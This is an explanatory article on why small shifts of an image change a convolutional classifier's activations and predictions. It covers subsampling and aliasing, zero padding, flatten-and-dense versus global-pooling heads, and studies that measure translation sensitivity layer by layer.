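# How shifting an image changes the activations of a convolutional classifier, and why small shifts can look out of distribution

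## Convolutional classifiers and what it means to shift an image

A convolutional neural network processes an image by passing many small filters over it, layer after layer. A convolutional classifier sorts images into a fixed list of classes, such as shirts or sandals. Its designers fit the filters to labelled training images and then run the network on images outside that set. In experiments, small shifts in an object's position often change the result, although people often assume that position makes no difference because the same filters pass over every part of the image.

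Take a picture of a shirt, 28 pixels wide and 28 high, and move it three pixels to the right and three pixels down. A person sees the same shirt. Marhaba (2022), in *Analysis of CNN Computational Profile Likelihood on Adversarial Attacks and Affine Transformations*, applied shifts of this size to training images of clothing and ran them through ten convolutional networks. Before the shift the networks classified between 94% and 99% of the images correctly; after it the average was 44.1%. Marhaba also gave each image a score for how unusual the numbers inside the network were, compared with those that training images of the same class produce. About 1.4% of the unshifted training images scored above the chosen threshold, against 57.1% of the shifted ones, which therefore counted as "out of distribution", or unlike the data behind the network's training. Even among the shifted images that the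 networks still classified correctly, about half scored above it. (These averages cover ten kinds of clothing, and the rate for shirts alone may differ.)

The result is odd because tolerance to shifts was a reason for choosing convolution. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, trace the idea to Kunihiko Fukushima, who in the 1980s described the neocognitron, a forerunner of today's networks. Fukushima argued that shifting the pattern would not change the final layer's response, because every layer was convolutional. His experiments also showed that the output stayed the same when he moved, rescaled or slightly deformed written characters, including characters absent from its training set.

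### From pixels to class scores

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A colour image consists of three such grids, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer holds a number of filters, each of them a small grid of weights, typically 3 by 3 or 5 by 5. The layer places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, adds up the products together with a constant, and records the sum at the matching place in a new grid. Then it moves the filter one pixel along and repeats the calculation. For a filter w with constant c, the output at row i and column j is

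y(i, j) = c + Σ w(u, v) · x(i + u, j + v),

where the sum runs over all positions (u, v) of the filter. The new grid is a feature map, and its values are high wherever the image resembles the pattern in the filter. Each value is an activation, meaning the number that one unit of the network outputs for a given image. A layer with 32 filters produces 32 feature maps, and each filter of the following layer spans all 32 at once.

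For example, the row of pixels 0 0 9 9 0 0 0 0 shows a bright bar on black. A filter with the two weights −1 and +1 subtracts each pixel from the next one. With an extra black pixel added at the right end, the outputs are 0 9 0 −9 0 0 0 0. The two nonzero outputs mark the edges of the bar and have opposite signs.

Most networks then apply a rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The row becomes 0 9 0 0 0 0 0 0. Without a step like this between them, stacked convolutions would be equivalent to one larger convolution.

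Max pooling shrinks the feature map by dividing it into blocks, usually 2 by 2, and keeping the largest value in each. In the one-row example, blocks of two turn eight numbers into four, 9 0 0 0. The stride is the distance from the start of one block to the start of the next. Convolutional layers can also have a stride. A layer with stride s keeps only every s-th position of the feature map, which is called subsampling.

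The network Marhaba experimented on most is a variant of LeNet, an early classifier of handwritten digits. It applies 32 filters of size 5 by 5, then 2-by-2 max pooling, then 64 more 5-by-5 filters, then 2-by-2 max pooling again. If each convolution pads the border with zeros to preserve the map's size, the pooling shrinks the grid from 28 by 28 to 14 by 14 and then to 7 by 7, leaving 64 feature maps of 49 activations each.

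The head comes next and turns the feature maps into class scores. Marhaba's networks have a flatten-and-dense head, which puts all the activations in one list (3,136 of them, under the same assumption about padding) and feeds it to a dense layer. Each unit in that layer has a separate weight for every entry in the list, so the activations from a collar in the upper left of the picture are multiplied by different weights than those from the same collar in the middle. In the LeNet variant, this dense layer has 1,024 units. It is also the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores, and Marhaba computed the unusualness score from its activations.

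The alternative is global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its mean over all positions, so 64 maps yield 64 numbers and the position of each activation is lost. This design needs far fewer weights. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) fitted both kinds of head to VGG-16, a standard network for photographs, with 160 classes. The version with global average pooling had 82,080 weights to train, which is 512 feature maps times 160 classes plus one constant per class. The flatten-and-dense version had 5,243,040, because each of the 64 positions in each map has its own weight for each class.

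The last layer outputs one score z for each class, and the softmax function converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j)).

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The class with the largest value is the network's prediction.

### Affine transformations, equivariance and invariance

A shift is the simplest member of a larger family. An affine transformation sends every point x of the image plane to the point

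x′ = Ax + b,

where A is a 2-by-2 matrix and b a pair of numbers. Straight lines stay straight under such a map. Translation, or shift, is the case A = I, the identity matrix, which leaves x′ = x + b. With b = (3, 3), the pixel at column 10 and row 12 moves to column 13 and row 15. Other matrices rotate, scale or shear the picture. A rotation about a point c combines both parts of the formula: x′ = R(x − c) + c, so A is the rotation matrix R and b equals c − Rc. Marhaba rotated the clothing images about their centre and also about their upper left corner, and the corner rotation eventually carries the garment out of the frame.

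Image software usually applies the map in reverse. For each pixel of the new image, it looks up the point in the old image that supplies its brightness. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues write the transformation this way, as i′(x) = i(Mx + b), where M and b describe the look-up, not the movement.

Two properties describe how a network, or a part of it, responds to such a change. Let x now stand for a whole image, T for a shift, and f for the function that the network or layer computes. The function is equivariant if shifting the input shifts the output by the corresponding amount:

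f(Tx) = T′f(x).

It is invariant if shifting the input leaves the output unchanged:

f(Tx) = f(x).

T′ has a prime because the output may be on a coarser grid than the image. For example, after two stride-2 poolings, shifting the image by four pixels shifts the feature map by one cell.

Equivariance does not imply invariance, as the bright bar shows. If the bar moves one pixel to the right, the row becomes 0 0 0 9 9 0 0 0, and convolution and ReLU give 0 0 9 0 0 0 0 0 instead of 0 9 0 0 0 0 0 0. The response has also moved one position to the right, so the two operations together are equivariant. They are not invariant, because the activations at the second and third positions have changed. A dense unit with weight 1 at the second position and 0 everywhere else would output 9 for the original row and 0 for the shifted one. The mean of the map is 9/8 in both cases, so a network that passed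 on only this mean would be invariant as long as the bar stayed inside the row.

Even in a perfectly equivariant layer, individual activations therefore change when the image moves, unless the feature maps are uniform. Changed activations in the early layers are thus not a sign of a fault. The prediction stays the same if a later part of the network removes the dependence on position, but real networks often fail to do this because they subsample between convolutions or end in a flatten-and-dense head.

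### Four operations that go by the name of shift

Shifting an image's content leaves a gap at one border and pushes pixels past the opposite one. Experimenters handle this in different ways, which produce different images.

In a cyclic shift, the pixels that leave at one edge reappear at the opposite edge. Shifting a row of n pixels by d gives the new row x′(i) = x((i − d) mod n), with positions counted from zero. The shift keeps every pixel value, and the reverse shift restores the original exactly. It adds only a seam where the former left and right edges meet, though the seam can cut an object in two if the object reaches the border. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues avoid black borders by tiling copies of the image into a mosaic, shifting the mosaic and cutting out a patch of the original size. If the copies are not mirrored, this is equivalent to a cyclic shift.

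Another option is to fill the gap with a blank value, usually black. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels that moves three pixels across and three down loses 159 of its 784 pixels, about a fifth. The object stays whole if the margin around it is wide enough. In their "embedding" test, Azulay and Weiss ensured a margin by shrinking each photograph until its shorter side measured 100 pixels and placing it at a random spot on a black field of 224 by 224. They then moved it by one pixel, so both versions contain the whole photograph. Few training pictures have such a wide black surround, so they also ran a variant in which a simple algorithm fills the surround with weighted averages of nearby pixels.

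Moving a crop window over a larger photograph is the kind of shift that comes closest to turning a camera slightly. When the window moves one pixel to the right, the leftmost column disappears, a new column enters on the right, and everything else moves one pixel to the left. The content changes slightly, but nothing in the picture looks artificial. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) resized photographs to 256 by 256 pixels and took 224 by 224 crops, the usual procedure for this kind of classifier. They used only test images in which the labelled object stayed fully visible in every crop.

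Cyclic shifts and crop shifts can lead to different conclusions. Shifman and Weiss tested a network built so that cyclic shifts never change its output. For about one test image in ten, moving the crop window by one pixel in at least one direction still altered the network's internal representation enough to change which stored image was the nearest match.

The remaining operation is a shift by a fraction of a pixel. No stored value lies at the required point, so the software has to interpolate between neighbours. For a shift to the right by a fraction a, linear interpolation gives

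x′(i) = (1 − a) · x(i) + a · x(i − 1).

Shifting the row 0 0 9 9 0 0 0 0 by half a pixel gives 0 0 4.5 9 4.5 0 0 0, which has softer edges. Finer patterns change more. Away from the ends, the stripes in 9 0 9 0 9 0 disappear into a uniform 4.5. Fractional shifts therefore change the interior of an image as well as its border. They are common in practice because software often shrinks a crop after taking it from a large photograph. If it halves the size of the crop, moving the crop window by one pixel shifts the content by half a pixel.

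Of these operations, only the cyclic shift always preserves every pixel value. A shift with blank fill preserves the object if the margin is wide enough. A crop shift replaces a small part of the scene with new content, and interpolation blurs fine detail.

### The image collections, and data augmentation

Common datasets differ in how much margin they leave around the object. MNIST contains 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. According to the collection's web page, *THE MNIST DATABASE*, every digit was scaled to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and placed with its centre of mass at the centre of the image. That leaves a margin of about four pixels, so a small shift usually pushes only background out of the frame.

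Fashion-MNIST has the same format and number of images as MNIST, but shows ten kinds of clothing. Each garment is scaled so that its longer side fills the frame. Shifting a shirt down three pixels can therefore cut off its hem, so some of the drop that Marhaba measured may come from clipping rather than position.

CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes of animals and vehicles. The standard version of ImageNet has more than a million training photographs of varying size in 1,000 classes. The object in an ImageNet photograph may be anywhere in the picture, though photographers tend to put it near the middle.

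Researchers rarely train ImageNet networks on unaltered photographs. They use data augmentation, which alters training images at random but keeps their labels, so that the network trains on more variety than the dataset contains. Azulay and Weiss describe the usual alteration for photographs as a crop of random size and position. The network therefore trains on the same photograph at many shifts and scales, and one would expect it to learn that neither affects the label. Augmentation doesn't change the network's structure, so any tolerance to shifts that it produces is in the weights.

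## Why convolution does not by itself make the output invariant

Convolution does not by itself make a classifier's output invariant, because when the image shifts, the feature map shifts with it. ReLU treats each value separately, so it leaves the values where they are. The argument that position makes no difference to the classifier therefore also relies on pooling over all positions. According to this argument, pooling discards the positions and the class scores depend only on what remains, so the scores cannot change.

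Each step holds under certain conditions, and one kind of network nearly meets them all. Ordinary classifiers violate these conditions when they subsample, when they end in a flatten-and-dense head, and at image borders.

### The proof for a network without subsampling

Take a single row of pixels x and shift it by d places, so that x′(i) = x(i − d). For a filter w with constant c, the convolution of the shifted row is

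y′(i) = c + Σ w(u) · x(i + u − d) = y(i − d).

The outputs are the old outputs, d places further along, whatever the weights are. Applying ReLU to both sides gives ReLU(y′(i)) = ReLU(y(i − d)), so the shift passes through that step as well. The next convolution receives a shifted input and the same reasoning applies again, through any number of layers. If r is a feature map of the last layer, then

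Σ r′(i) = Σ r(i − d) = Σ r(i),

because the sums contain the same terms in a different order. Global average pooling divides this sum by the number of positions. The layer that computes the class scores thus receives the same input before and after the shift.

Azulay and Weiss state the result for any response that moves with the image, including one built from many linear and nonlinear operations, as long as none of them subsamples. This geometric invariance holds for any image and any weights, even random ones, so it does not depend on training. To test it, they trained two small networks on CIFAR-10, one with subsampling and one without. Both were about 80% accurate. The one without subsampling was fully invariant to shifts, even when they shrank the images to sizes that never occurred in training and placed them on a black background. Without subsampling, however, every layer has to work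 at full resolution, which Azulay and Weiss do not consider feasible for large photographs.

The proof also assumes that every value still has a position on the grid after the image shifts. This is true on an infinite grid, or for a cyclic shift if the convolution also wraps around the edges. An ordinary image has borders, and the lecture notes *Machine Learning* (2025) point out that the way a layer handles them determines how equivariant it is near them.

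### Subsampling and aliasing

In *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments*, Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak (2026) attribute the lack of shift invariance mainly to downsampling (pooling and strided convolution). Designers keep these operations because they save computation and enlarge the receptive field, the area of the image that can influence a given unit.

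Suppose a layer keeps every second value of a feature map. Shifting the map by two pixels moves the output by one cell. A one-pixel shift would need to move it by half a cell, which the coarser grid cannot represent. Instead, the layer keeps the values it previously dropped. With the stripes 9 0 9 0 9 0, it keeps 9 9 9 before a cyclic shift of one pixel and 0 0 0 after it, so the stripes are lost in both cases. This distortion, called aliasing, occurs when a signal is sampled too coarsely to capture its finest detail.

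The strides of successive layers multiply. Azulay and Weiss put the total subsampling factor of InceptionResNetV2, a large image classifier, at 60. We can therefore expect exact invariance only for shifts that are multiples of 60 pixels both horizontally and vertically, or one shift in 3,600.

Max pooling takes the maximum over a window at every position and then subsamples the result (Zhang, 2019, *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*). The table shows both steps for a row with two bright pixels and windows of width 2.

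| Shift | Row | Maximum at every position | Every second value kept | Sum of kept values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 5 5 0 0 0 0 | 0 5 5 5 0 0 0 0 | 0 5 0 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 5 5 0 0 0 | 0 0 5 5 5 0 0 0 | 0 5 5 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 0 0 0 5 5 0 0 | 0 0 0 5 5 5 0 0 | 0 0 5 0 | 5 |

Taking the maximum at every position gives three fives that move with the row and always sum to 15. Subsampling then keeps one or two of them, depending on where they fall on the coarse grid, so a one-pixel shift can change the total from 5 to 10. Global average pooling cannot undo this, because it receives only the values that subsampling kept.

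Average pooling would keep the sum at 5 in this example, giving 0 5 0 0, then 0 2.5 2.5 0, then 0 0 5 0. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021) explains that averaging acts as a blur before subsampling, but also cites earlier evidence that networks with max pooling generalise better.

Alabau-Bosque and colleagues found the same periodic pattern in the accuracy of a simple MNIST classifier with a pooling layer followed by global average pooling. They tested pooling widths of 2, 3 and 4, moving the digits across the frame each time. Accuracy peaked when the shift was a multiple of the pooling width and fell in between, which is hard to explain by anything except the pooling grid.

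### Shiftable feature maps

A subsampled network can still be invariant to one-pixel shifts if its feature maps are smooth enough. Eero Simoncelli and colleagues defined the relevant property, shiftability, in 1992, and Azulay and Weiss applied it to global pooling. A feature map r with subsampling factor s is shiftable if its value at any position x, including the dropped ones, can be interpolated from the kept values:

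r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) · r(xᵢ).

Here the xᵢ are the kept positions, and B is a fixed function that determines the weight of each kept value from its distance to x. By the Shannon-Nyquist sampling theorem, such a B exists if and only if the sampling frequency is at least twice the highest frequency in the map. For a stride of 2, the map therefore cannot contain a pattern that repeats more often than once every four positions. The stripes above fail this condition because they repeat every two positions.

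For a shiftable map, the sum over the kept positions is a fixed fraction of the sum over all positions. The proof takes three lines:

Σₓ r(x) = Σₓ Σᵢ r(xᵢ) · B(x − xᵢ)

= Σᵢ r(xᵢ) · Σₓ B(x − xᵢ)

= K · Σᵢ r(xᵢ).

K is the total weight of B. It is the same for every kept position, because moving the centre of B only relabels the terms of the sum. The sum over all positions does not change when the image shifts, by the proof for the network without subsampling. A shifted map is as smooth as the original, so the formula still applies to it. The sum over the kept positions therefore stays the same, and global average pooling gives an invariant result.

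This guarantee covers only the sum of the activations. After a one-pixel shift, the layer samples the same smooth curve at different points, so the individual activations change even when their sum does not. A score that compares activations one by one before global pooling can therefore rise even when the network's prediction stays the same.

Whether a map is shiftable depends on how sharply its units respond. Azulay and Weiss give the example of a unit that detects part of an object, such as an eye. If the unit fires only when the eye is exactly at the centre of its receptive field, a layer with stride 2 will detect the eye at even pixels and miss it at odd ones. If the response falls off gradually, neighbouring units each respond partly, and their total can stay constant as the eye moves. The same holds for some deformations, where parts of the image move by different amounts, provided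 that each detector's response and receptive field stay within one moving part.

### Why blurring first is no guarantee

The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur a signal before subsampling it, which removes the detail the coarser grid cannot represent. This is enough in a linear system, because later linear operations cannot bring back the frequencies that the blur removed, but ReLU is nonlinear and can create new ones.

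Azulay and Weiss demonstrate this with a row containing a single bright pixel and a copy of that row shifted by one position. They blur both rows with the filter 1 4 6 4 1, keep every second value, and apply a ReLU with a threshold of 5.

| Row | Original | Blurred | Subsampled | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 0 4 4 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| Shifted | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 | 1 6 1 0 | 0 6 0 0 |
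| Sums | 1 and 1 | 16 and 16 | 8 and 8 | 0 and 6 |

Up to the third step everything goes as the theorem promises. The sums agree, and each is half the sum before subsampling, so K is 2. Then the ReLU removes the first row's response entirely and leaves a 6 in the second. (Their version passes values above the threshold unchanged. The more usual form, max(0, z − 5), gives sums of 0 and 1, which leads to the same conclusion.)

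ReLU can cause aliasing even after subsampling, because applying it to the kept values gives the same result as applying it to the full map and then subsampling. On the full map, the threshold turns the smooth hill 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 into the spike 0 0 0 6 0 0 0, which subsampling either keeps or misses. Azulay and Weiss show that later convolutions can also be moved before the subsampling if their filters are spread out by the subsampling factor to match the full grid. Any fine detail that the later layers would create on that grid therefore counts as aliasing on the coarse one.

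Even an ideal low-pass filter, which removes every frequency above the limit and keeps the rest, does not solve the problem. After subsampling, both rows sum to exactly 1, but one has a single peak of height 1, while the other's highest values are about 0.64. Any threshold between those heights preserves the peak and erases the other row.

Blurring is certain to work in one case, when every layer except the last has stride 1 and a suitable pooling window precedes the final subsampling. The result is then shiftable because no nonlinearity comes between that subsampling and the global pooling. Classifiers normally subsample at several depths with nonlinearities in between, and then shiftability depends on the weights and constants learned in training.

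### Why the head matters even without aliasing

In the earlier example with two bright pixels and max pooling, shifts of zero, one and two pixels gave the pooled rows 0 5 0 0, 0 5 5 0 and 0 0 5 0. Global average pooling turns these rows into 1.25, 2.5 and 1.25, so its output is the same for shifts of zero and two pixels but different for a shift of one.

In a flatten-and-dense head, a dense unit with weights 0, 1, −1 and 0 outputs 5 for the first row and 0 for the second. For the third row it computes −5, which ReLU turns into 0. The two-pixel shift involved no aliasing, since the pooled pattern moved by exactly one cell and its values did not change. The unit's output still fell from 5 to 0 because the same activation was multiplied by a different weight.

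A dense unit can be invariant to shifts if its weights for a given feature map are equal at every position, which amounts to averaging the map. The architecture doesn't force these weights to be equal, so any invariance in a dense head is learned. Even if the convolutional layers are perfectly equivariant, the network's output can still change when the image shifts.

Both faults apply to the shifted clothing images. In Marhaba's LeNet variant, a shift of three pixels across and down does not line up with the final grid, because the grid's cells are four pixels apart. A four-pixel shift would line up, except for effects at the border, but it would still change the inputs to the dense units whose activations Marhaba scored.

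Alabau-Bosque and colleagues measured how much the head of VGG-16 contributes to its sensitivity to shifts. They kept the pretrained convolutional layers and compared different heads on test photographs shifted by up to 50 pixels in each direction. With the flatten-and-dense head, accuracy averaged 0.64 over all shifts, and the average drop in accuracy from the centred image was 0.09. A head with global average pooling and a single dense layer raised accuracy to 0.664 and reduced the drop to 0.06. Another head kept all the flattened inputs and added pooled values from several depths. Its drop was still 0.09, so adding invariant inputs did little as long as the position-dependent ones remained.

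Pooling removed about a third of the loss in this comparison. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues attribute the rest to aliasing in the pooling layers, but some of it may come from the zero padding that VGG-16 also applies to its feature maps.

### How the border gives away position

A 5-by-5 filter centred on a corner pixel extends two pixels beyond the image. The usual solution is "same" convolution, which pads the image with just enough zeros to make the output the same size as the original image.

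Zero padding lets a filter respond to absolute position. Take a filter with weights 0, 0 and 1, so that each output copies the input value one place to its right. The row 0 0 0 0 1 becomes 0 0 0 1 0, but the row 1 0 0 0 0 becomes 0 0 0 0 0, because the 1 moves past the left edge of the output and is lost. The maximum over all positions is 1 for the first row and 0 for the second, so even after global pooling, the result depends on which end of the row the bright pixel was on.

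Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, trained a network to tell whether a patch was in the top left or bottom right corner of an image. The network had one convolutional layer with a single 5-by-5 filter, zero padding, ReLU and global max pooling. It classified the images perfectly, although the patch was identical in both positions and a translation-invariant network could only have guessed.

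They also counted how many times a sliding filter uses each input position. For a filter five values wide, the count is 5 away from the border. With zero-padded "same" convolution, the two positions nearest the border have counts of 3 and 4. "Valid" convolution, which uses no padding, lowers the counts near the border further, to 1, 2, 3 and 4. Circular padding, which fills the margin with values from the opposite side, gives every position a count of 5. So does "full" convolution, which adds enough zeros for every filter weight to be applied to every position.

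To test whether networks would exploit the difference, Kayhan and van Gemert made small images of a red block and a green block on black. The label depended only on which colour was on the left, but in training one class always appeared near the top and the other near the bottom. A second test set swapped these positions. The networks had four convolutional layers and global max pooling.

| Border handling | Accuracy, same places as in training | Accuracy, places swapped |
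|---|---|---|
| Valid, no padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Same, zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Same, circular padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full, zero padding | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Random guessing would give 50%. The networks with valid and zero-padded same convolution had learned the vertical position of the blocks instead of their order, so swapping the positions reversed nearly all their answers. The other networks did equally well on both sets.

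These edge effects spread inward with depth. If we repeatedly apply a filter that adds up three neighbours to a row of seven ones, with zeros outside the row, the first layer gives 2 3 3 3 3 3 2, the second 5 8 9 9 9 8 5, and the third 13 22 26 27 26 22 13. After three layers, only the middle value is what it would be on an endless row, even though every input value was the same. *CoordGate* (2024) describes the same inward spread in feature maps. The effect also appears in networks that generate images. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) treats the zeros in a local patch as evidence of whether the patch lies in a corner, at an edge or in the interior.

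Kayhan and van Gemert measured how far the influence of the image edge reaches in photographs. They placed shrunken ImageNet pictures in one of two corners of a black square, then surrounded the square with increasingly wide black borders. ResNet-18, a classifier of moderate depth, could still distinguish the two locations with a border of 128 pixels. No pixel in a standard 224 by 224 input is more than 112 pixels from an edge, so the influence could reach the whole image. BagNet-33, whose receptive field is limited to 33 by 33 pixels, failed at such distances, which is consistent with the edge signal spreading through the layers.

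These networks, apart from some with frozen weights, had learned to report location. In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) tested whether classifiers also encode position without being trained to report it. They froze VGG-16 and ResNet-152 after training on ImageNet and fitted a single small convolutional layer to their feature maps. For every photograph, the layer's target was the same image, which brightens steadily from left to right. The rank correlation between output and target was 0.74 for VGG-16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152, but 0.01 when they fitted the layer directly to pixels. On plain white images, the two networks' correlations rose to 0.87 and 0.99, so the signal could not have come from objects in the scene.

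Removing the zero padding from VGG-16 lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.38. Padding is therefore a major source of the signal, but much of it remains unexplained. One reason, based on Kayhan and van Gemert's count, may be that convolution without padding also treats border positions differently. The comparison is also imperfect because Islam and colleagues kept weights that had been trained with padding.

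The two groups seem to disagree about wider padding because their experiments measured different things. Kayhan and van Gemert found that full convolution removed the dependence on location. When Islam and colleagues added padding to the small layer they had fitted to pixels, the correlation rose from 0.01 to 0.27 with one ring of zeros and to 0.40 with two, which is full convolution for a 3-by-3 filter. A wide ring of zeros can both make the edge easier to detect from inside the map and keep every response to an object within the map. A global maximum depends only on the second effect.

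In a later test, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (*Position, Padding and Predictions*, 2021) trained a five-layer network with each type of padding and again recovered a left-to-right map. The correlation was 0.41 with zero padding, 0.30 with circular padding, and between 0.20 and 0.22 with the remaining types, including no padding. They suggest that circular padding marks the border because it joins pixels from opposite sides of a photograph, which rarely match. Circular padding may have revealed no position in the test with red and green blocks because the background was black on both sides of the seam. *An Investigation on The Position Encoding in Vision-Based Dynamics Prediction* (2024) supports this explanation. On uniform inputs, and without added constants in the filters, padding that copied existing edge values left the maps uniform, so they carried no position.

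Global average pooling does not necessarily remove position information from the feature maps. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) placed CIFAR-10 pictures in the cells of a black grid and trained a ResNet-18 to name the cell, with global average pooling as its last operation. It was always right on grids of up to 7 by 7 cells. Pooling discards where each map is active, but if one map responds only to objects in the upper left and another only to objects in the lower right, their averages still reveal the object's location. When they shuffled the order of the averages before a final dense layer, accuracy on the 7-by-7 grid fell to 21%. When the networks had to name the object instead, shuffling reduced accuracy only from 82% to 70%.

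## How activations change from layer to layer

Position can thus affect activations even in the last layers, and several groups have measured how strongly. Their results can seem to conflict because the groups measured different things: how much the activations change, whether that change affects the evidence for a class, and whether the predicted label changes. Most of this work dates from 2016 to 2023 and covers networks that are small or old by today's standards.

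Suppose a penultimate layer has three units, with activations a, b and c. The score for "shirt" is a + c and the score for "sandal" is b + c. The table shows one image and three possible outcomes of shifting it. Distances are Euclidean, the square root of the summed squared differences.

| Image | Activations a, b, c | Distance moved | Probability of "shirt" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.88 | shirt |
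| Outcome A | 3, 1, 6 | 6 | 0.88 | shirt |
| Outcome B | 2.5, 1.5, 0 | 0.7 | 0.73 | shirt |
| Outcome C | 1.5, 2.5, 0 | 2.1 | 0.27 | sandal |

The activations move furthest in outcome A, but the probabilities stay the same because c adds the same amount to both class scores. In outcome C, the label changes even though the activations move only about a third as far. A score that compares activations unit by unit, as Marhaba's does, can therefore rise in outcome A even though accuracy would not change.

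### Distances between outputs

Kauderer-Abrams (2018), in *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, introduced the translation-sensitivity map to show how much a network's output depends on position. He placed MNIST digits in a black frame of 40 by 40 pixels and moved each test digit by up to ten pixels in either direction along both axes, which kept the whole digit in view. For every position he compared the network's class scores f with those for the unshifted digit:

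d = ‖f(Tx) − f(x)‖ / m,

where m is the median distance between the score vectors of different classes. A value of 0 means perfect invariance. At 1, the output has moved as far as the typical distance from one digit class to another. He averaged the maps over many images of each class, and then over all shifts of the same length to obtain a curve of sensitivity against distance.

Dividing by m makes networks with different score ranges comparable. The result measures only how far the scores moved, so a value of 1 does not prove that the label changed. The scores may have moved without any other class overtaking the original one. An image close to the boundary between two classes can also change its label at a much lower value.

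Kauderer-Abrams used the maps to compare architecture with data augmentation. He built five networks with one or two convolutional layers and up to two pooling layers, each followed by a dense layer of 100 units. He trained every network once on 50,000 centred digits and once on four randomly shifted copies of each of 12,500 digits. Both training sets had 50,000 images, so any difference had to come from the shifts rather than the amount of data. All the networks reached 98% to 99% test accuracy.

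The networks trained on shifted digits were far less sensitive to position. Even the simplest of them, with one convolutional layer and no pooling, was less sensitive than a network with two convolutional and two pooling layers trained on centred digits. Deeper networks were less sensitive than shallower ones when trained with this augmentation, but the number of layers made no consistent difference without it. In a second experiment, which used networks with four convolutional layers, filters five pixels wide gave somewhat more invariance than filters three pixels wide, but augmentation again had the largest effect.

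Kauderer-Abrams concluded that architecture is a secondary factor in translation invariance. That holds for the designs he compared, but they all ended by flattening the feature maps and passing them to dense layers. He did not test global average pooling without subsampling, where the architecture itself provides invariance.

### Comparing layers inside the network

In *Tracking Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Myburgh, Mouton and Davel (2021) computed the maps for layers inside the network. They trained classifiers with three convolutional layers, each followed by 2-by-2 max pooling, then a dense layer of 500 units and an output layer of ten. They added a six-pixel black border to MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and tested every combination of horizontal and vertical shifts from −10 to 10 pixels, for a total of 441 positions per image, including the original.

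Euclidean distance is awkward for comparing layers because activations may be large in one layer and small in another. Myburgh and colleagues therefore used cosine similarity, which ignores the lengths of the two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. On MNIST, both measures correlated strongly with classification accuracy.

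One study found that similarity was much higher at the ten outputs than after the last convolutional block on both of its datasets, and attributed most of the network's invariance to the dense layers. Pictures of the last feature maps support part of this account, since shifting the input still visibly shifted the response there.

The size of the effect is harder to judge. Myburgh and colleagues warn that cosine similarity tends to fall as the number of dimensions grows, and the last feature maps in the MNIST networks contain 5 × 5 × 30 = 750 activations, while the output has ten. Cosine similarity also penalises equivariance. The maps 0 9 0 0 and 0 0 9 0 have a similarity of 0, although they contain the same response one place apart.

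They also removed the zero padding, so that larger filters produced smaller final maps. On MNIST, invariance rose clearly when the last map shrank to a single position, which left no room for the response to move. On CIFAR-10, map size had little effect, but the smallest final map tested was still 2 by 2.

Azulay and Weiss tested whether the change in activations at a given depth affects classification. They took three networks already trained on ImageNet and fitted new output layers, called readouts, to classify photographs from the activations of an intermediate layer. One of the networks, InceptionResNetV2, has 134 layers, which allows readouts at many depths. They then shifted the crop window diagonally by one pixel and recorded whether the readout's predicted class changed.

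Shifting the image changed the predicted class less than 5% of the time for readouts from early layers, and more often for readouts from deeper layers. The average change in the probability of the original top class also grew with depth. Measuring this probability is useful because the predicted class can change when two classes are almost tied, even if their probabilities barely move.

These results seem to contradict those of Myburgh and colleagues, whose networks became less sensitive towards the output, but the two groups tested different things. Azulay and Weiss used one-pixel shifts in deep networks for photographs, where repeated subsampling makes the later feature maps depend on the exact alignment of the image with the grid. Myburgh and colleagues averaged over much larger shifts in small networks, and counted any movement of a feature map as a change, even if it would not affect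 a suitable readout. Readouts from early layers are also probably less accurate, so their answers may be stable but wrong.

The feature maps that Azulay and Weiss show fit their explanation. As they moved an object vertically, the responses in VGG-16 moved with it, and even in the blurred final map, the total response seemed to stay roughly the same. In the two more modern networks, the responses were sharper, and the final layers responded to the object at one position but not at another.

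### Variance of single units

A distance between whole layers can hide the behaviour of individual units. Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, defined a measure for each unit by comparing two sources of variation. They run a set of images through the network at a set of shifts and compute

NV = (mean variance across shifts of the same image) / (mean variance across images at the same shift).

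The normalised variance (NV) of a unit is its variance across shifts divided by its variance across images. Suppose a unit outputs 4, 5 and 6 for three positions of one image, and 14, 15 and 16 for the same positions of another. Its variance is 1 across shifts and 50 across images, so its NV is 0.02 and it is nearly invariant to shifts. If the outputs were instead 0, 10 and 20 for the first image and 2, 12 and 22 for the second, the NV would be 100/2 = 50, because the output would depend far more on the object's position than on which image contains it.

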